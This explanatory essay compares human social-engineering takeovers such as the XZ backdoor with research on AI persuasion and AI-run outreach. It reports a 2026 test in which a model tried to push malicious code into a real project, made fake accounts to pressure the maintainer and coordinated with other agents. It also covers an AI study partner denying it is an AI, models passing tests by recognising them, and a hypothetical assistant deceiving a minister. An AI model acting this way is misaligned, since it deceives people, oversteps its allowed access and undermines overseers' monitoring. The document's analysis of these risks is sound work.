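Others have approached maintainers in similar ways. Two weeks after Freund's warning, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering Takeovers*, described emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used web software. The senders had done little work on a popular project but wanted to become its maintainers, citing urgent security problems that they did not specify. The foundation refused, and its staff noticed a similar pattern at two projects elsewhere. These senders were much less patient than Jia Tan, which may be why they stood out. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), nobody had yet tried to search other projects automatically for behaviour like Jia Tan's, which may partly explain why so few cases are known.

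The bias also depends on how often failures go unnoticed. Suppose 20 of 100 operations succeed, and the public learns of half the failures and a tenth of the successes. It sees 40 failures and two successes, a success rate of about 5% instead of the true 20%. But when a maintainer ignores a pushy stranger, there is no record of an attack. If the public learned of the same two successes but only four of the 80 failures, the visible success rate would be 33%, and such operations would look easier than they are.

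There may also be few places where a hidden backdoor would be as valuable. Freund guesses that OpenSSH depended on about ten projects, and expects developers to watch them more closely. Schneier thinks hundreds of obscure libraries are similarly important. Both could be right, because Freund is counting routes into one login program, while Schneier has all kinds of software in mind.

Undetected successes are a good reason to raise one's estimate of how often deceivers get inside important systems, but a weaker reason to think that anyone has gained decisive power, because using that much power against governments and armies would be very hard to hide.

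## AI systems that do the outreach themselves

All the deceivers so far were human, as far as anyone knows. Researchers have recently begun to measure what happens when an AI system conducts the conversations itself. In July 2026, a model under test tried something much like the XZ operation without anyone asking it to.

### A week of friendly messages

Scam compounds already use AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers. In the 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, everyone described using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than the fees for AI models. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their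 trust, so an AI that did this well could replace most of the workforce.

The researchers tested how well an AI could do this on 22 people, drawn mainly from a university community. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI system that paused before replying, made small typing errors and denied being an AI. The human partners had six hours of training and followed a similar plan, based on real scammers' playbooks. All the conversations were platonic.

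Afterwards, participants answered questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and less clear for reliability (p = 0.076). Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

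On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human partners 18%, or about ten and four people in a group of 22. Since every participant had both an AI and a human partner, the strength of this result depends on how many people installed both apps. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if no one installed both. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some participants may also have preferred one app to the other.

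Installing a harmless app is a much smaller favour than handing over one's savings, let alone the password to an employer's network. The human partners also lacked a real scammer's months of practice. And because the researchers had told participants to keep talking, the experiment did not test whether an AI could get a stranger to reply.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It may also mean that the clues were there all along and that a warning at the start would have protected many participants.

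### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Experiments on political persuasion are much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models shifted opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points more than a control condition did. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so an initial shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4.

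In the experiments, giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, which gives little support to the idea that an AI persuades by finding each person's weak spot. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked better, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Larger models were more persuasive too, but using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Differences in how developers refined a model after initial training could matter more.

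A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders who had cash incentives to win. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
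| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI limited to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

Much of the AI's lead came from how much it could write and how quickly, as the last row shows. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced almost 300 words nearly instantly. When the AI was held to the debaters' pace, it was only as persuasive as they were. So these systems do not seem to have a persuasive technique that the best humans lack, but matching world-class debaters is already significant for a system that can hold thousands of conversations at once. In the same series of experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

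A power-seeking AI would need to change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But supplying facts, the best method for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight methods for getting people to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with a petition, and mostly got signatures from people who already supported it.

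This favours an agent that wants a few helpers rather than a majority, since it could look for sympathisers and leave everyone else alone. It would still have to get them to talk. The researchers paid their participants, and they suspect that outside a paid survey the main bottleneck is getting people to engage, more than choosing the right technique. Suppose an AI writes to a million strangers and 1% of them agree to a conversation. An effect of 19.7 points would then produce about 2,000 extra signatures. Even if the AI persuaded everyone who agreed to talk, it would gain at most 10,000.

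### Fake accounts in a hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In a July 2026 hacking exercise, it asked several of them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens had pressed Lasse Collin. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

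The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the model, and only narrowly.

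Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, the model then usually said that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every replay the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

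The researchers think the model's reasoning was a kind of motivated reasoning. Its bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which let the model carry on. They can't be sure, since they had to rely on the model's written reasoning and did not know the details of its training.

They also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were fake. The other six did so in at most 8% of runs, and two never did. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. Nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would last if those models believed nobody was watching.

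### Aim, time horizon and coordination

AISI concluded that Mythos 5 acted as it did to complete the exercise. It was not trying to make money, and there is no sign that it was seeking power. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, but the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

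The incident is a small example of instrumental convergence. Access to other people's software is useful for many purposes, and a model pursued it to complete a test exercise. But a model that cares only about its task probably has no use for the access once the task is done, much as a fraudster loses interest in a ministry official who has paid. How far the model goes would depend on how much the task requires. A person who wants power could also give an AI the task of gaining it, and the model's own indifference to power would be no protection.

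All the unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, whereas Jia Tan worked for 29 months. On long tasks, AI models work from summaries of what they have already done, so a plan can outlast their working memory. The replays suggest that a plan can also persist when those summaries contain a good deal of contrary information. By contrast, the AI in the romance experiment once forgot a participant's name and sometimes introduced itself again, although it ran on models from 2024 and early 2025 that are now far out of date.

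Replacement by a newer model is a bigger obstacle to plans that take years. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs in the invented scenarios. It would probably have abandoned a scheme that Mythos 5 had begun, unless it behaved well only because it suspected a test.

Some of the agents in the incident also coordinated. One left public messages offering to work with any others attempting the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. Unlike rival scam crews, the agents all had the same task and nothing to gain by competing.

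Cooperation between copies has a drawback, though. Copies of a model share its blind spots, so a mistake that exposes one is likely to recur in the others, whereas one human conspirator may be careful where another is careless. When AISI noticed one suspicious run, it stopped all the runs and then searched the records of all 122.

### Shutdown instead of prison

Switching off an AI system or cutting off its internet access can be far quicker than prosecuting a person. The owner of a computer can turn it off without anyone's permission, but police have to identify a suspect, find a country willing to make an arrest and convince a court. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. Sergei Mavrodi, by contrast, hid from the Russian police for years, and Chen Zhi allegedly ran scam compounds for about a decade. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than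 0.05% of the people behind romance scams.

The owner has to notice that something is wrong. AISI's alert came three days after the first unsanctioned action, from general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the exercise. AISI lost nothing by ending a test, but a company that earned billions from a model, or an army that planned its operations with one, would have reasons to wait for better evidence before shutting it down. Cambodian officials had similar reasons to leave the compounds alone. If thieves copy a model, or its developer releases it for anyone to download, the developer can no longer switch off every copy.

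Prosecution also deters people whom the police never catch. The threat of shutdown can deter only an AI that foresees it and would rather keep running. Such an AI might behave well, or it might take more care to avoid notice, and the two can look the same from outside. Retraining goes further than prison because it can change how every future copy behaves. But a model that has learned to recognise tests passes them just as a reformed one does, which is the same problem that arose with Anthropic's newer models.

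A systems administrator who knowingly gives an AI illegal access risks prison, while the AI does not. The administrator is in much the same position as a money mule who ends up with the debt. An AI that needed knowing accomplices would have to find people willing to take that risk. It would do better with people who, like Collin, don't know what they are helping with and have done nothing a court would punish.

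### The adviser in the office

In all these experiments, the AI was a stranger to the people it talked to. Some people who worry about AI persuasion expect the danger to come from a familiar assistant instead. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. These users start the conversations themselves, so a familiar assistant would hardly face the problem of getting people to talk to it, which limited the outreach to a million strangers.

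The argument involves a hypothetical minister whose AI assistant summarises her reading, drafts her letters and checks her staff's figures. It is right so often that double-checking it wastes her time, and colleagues who trust theirs get more done. One day it tells her, falsely, that an adviser she has known for years is working against her. A staff memo and a think-tank report seem to confirm this, but both relied on the same AI. When she asks for opposing evidence, the assistant shows her the weakest. She has no particular reason to doubt the claim, since the assistant has told her surprising things before that turned out to be true.

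The assistant only has to convince her of something a little unusual that affects a decision, which doesn't require superhuman persuasion. This resembles how Collin came to trust Jia Tan after a long run of useful work.

One reply is that governments already cope with misaligned advisers. Human experts exaggerate the threats their field studies, and many have political biases. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little. This causes problems, but it has not destroyed democracies, and biased AI advisers might do no more harm. Developers will also probably limit what their models say on the most important subjects, such as whether AI systems can be trusted.

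The defender of the argument answered that human advisers have been tolerable because any one of them struggles to influence many decision-makers, and because politicians have still done most of their own thinking about whether an adviser is right and what the adviser stands to gain. An AI could serve thousands of officials as expert, secretary and news service at once, and would choose much of what they read when they tried to check its advice. The critic accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AI systems far more capable than today's. But he thought the trouble would then come from the systems' competence, and that it was misleading to call this persuasion.

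If officials defer to an AI because it is usually right, we can learn very little about its influence from response rates to cold messages. Human advisers are a better comparison, but an imperfect one, because they make different mistakes and contradict each other, which gives a minister who consults five of them some protection. Five officials who consult the same model may all receive the same error. Disagreement among rival AI systems could restore some of that protection, if the systems did not collude and the minister could tell which to believe.

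A British case shows how an AI's mistake can enter an official decision without any intent to deceive. Police justified keeping an Israeli football club's fans away from a match by citing a past visit by the club that an AI system had invented. Outsiders discovered the error, and the local police chief stepped down. A misleading judgement about a colleague's loyalty is harder to check than an invented football match.

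An AI that lied to many officials would also leave evidence. Its developer or the government would often have records of the conversations, and investigators could compare what it had told different people. AISI could reconstruct the July incident because it had the full transcripts. But investigators would need a reason to look, and they might well use an AI to search the records.

### Which bottlenecks AI eases

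AI outreach has the clearest advantage in finding willing people, because an AI can give personal attention to far more of them than a canvasser or a fraudster can. In text, it is also at least as persuasive as the best humans researchers have tested. But participants in those experiments had already agreed to take part, and most cold outreach fails at getting people to engage at all. AI assistants avoid that step because their users come to them, but nobody has yet measured how far an assistant could lead a user astray over months or years of good advice.

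There is much less evidence about loyalty. The political experiments followed opinions for a month, and most of the effect had gone by then. None tested whether a person would stand by an AI when doing so required sacrifice, as some of Guo Wengui's followers stood by him. Copies of an AI might replace some human helpers, but the AI would still need loyalty from the rest.

The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance scams through three automatic filters, and none of the filters identified any of them, because the messages looked like ordinary friendly conversation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed an earlier incident in which Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. But AISI's general monitoring caught the model, and so did a maintainer with no special equipment.

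Those two reactions are also the best evidence on how incumbents respond, but both came from people who could refuse or stop the model and lose almost nothing. No experiment has tested an AI against a court, a bank or a security service that had come to depend on that AI.

No one has tested whether an AI can turn compliance into control. Participants installed an app, signed a petition or gave a little money to charity, and none of these actions gave the AI authority over anyone. Mythos 5 tried to get access to software and failed. Researchers could hardly run a realistic experiment in which an AI tries to win over generals or judges, so evidence on this bottleneck will probably have to come from simulations, human history or unplanned incidents.
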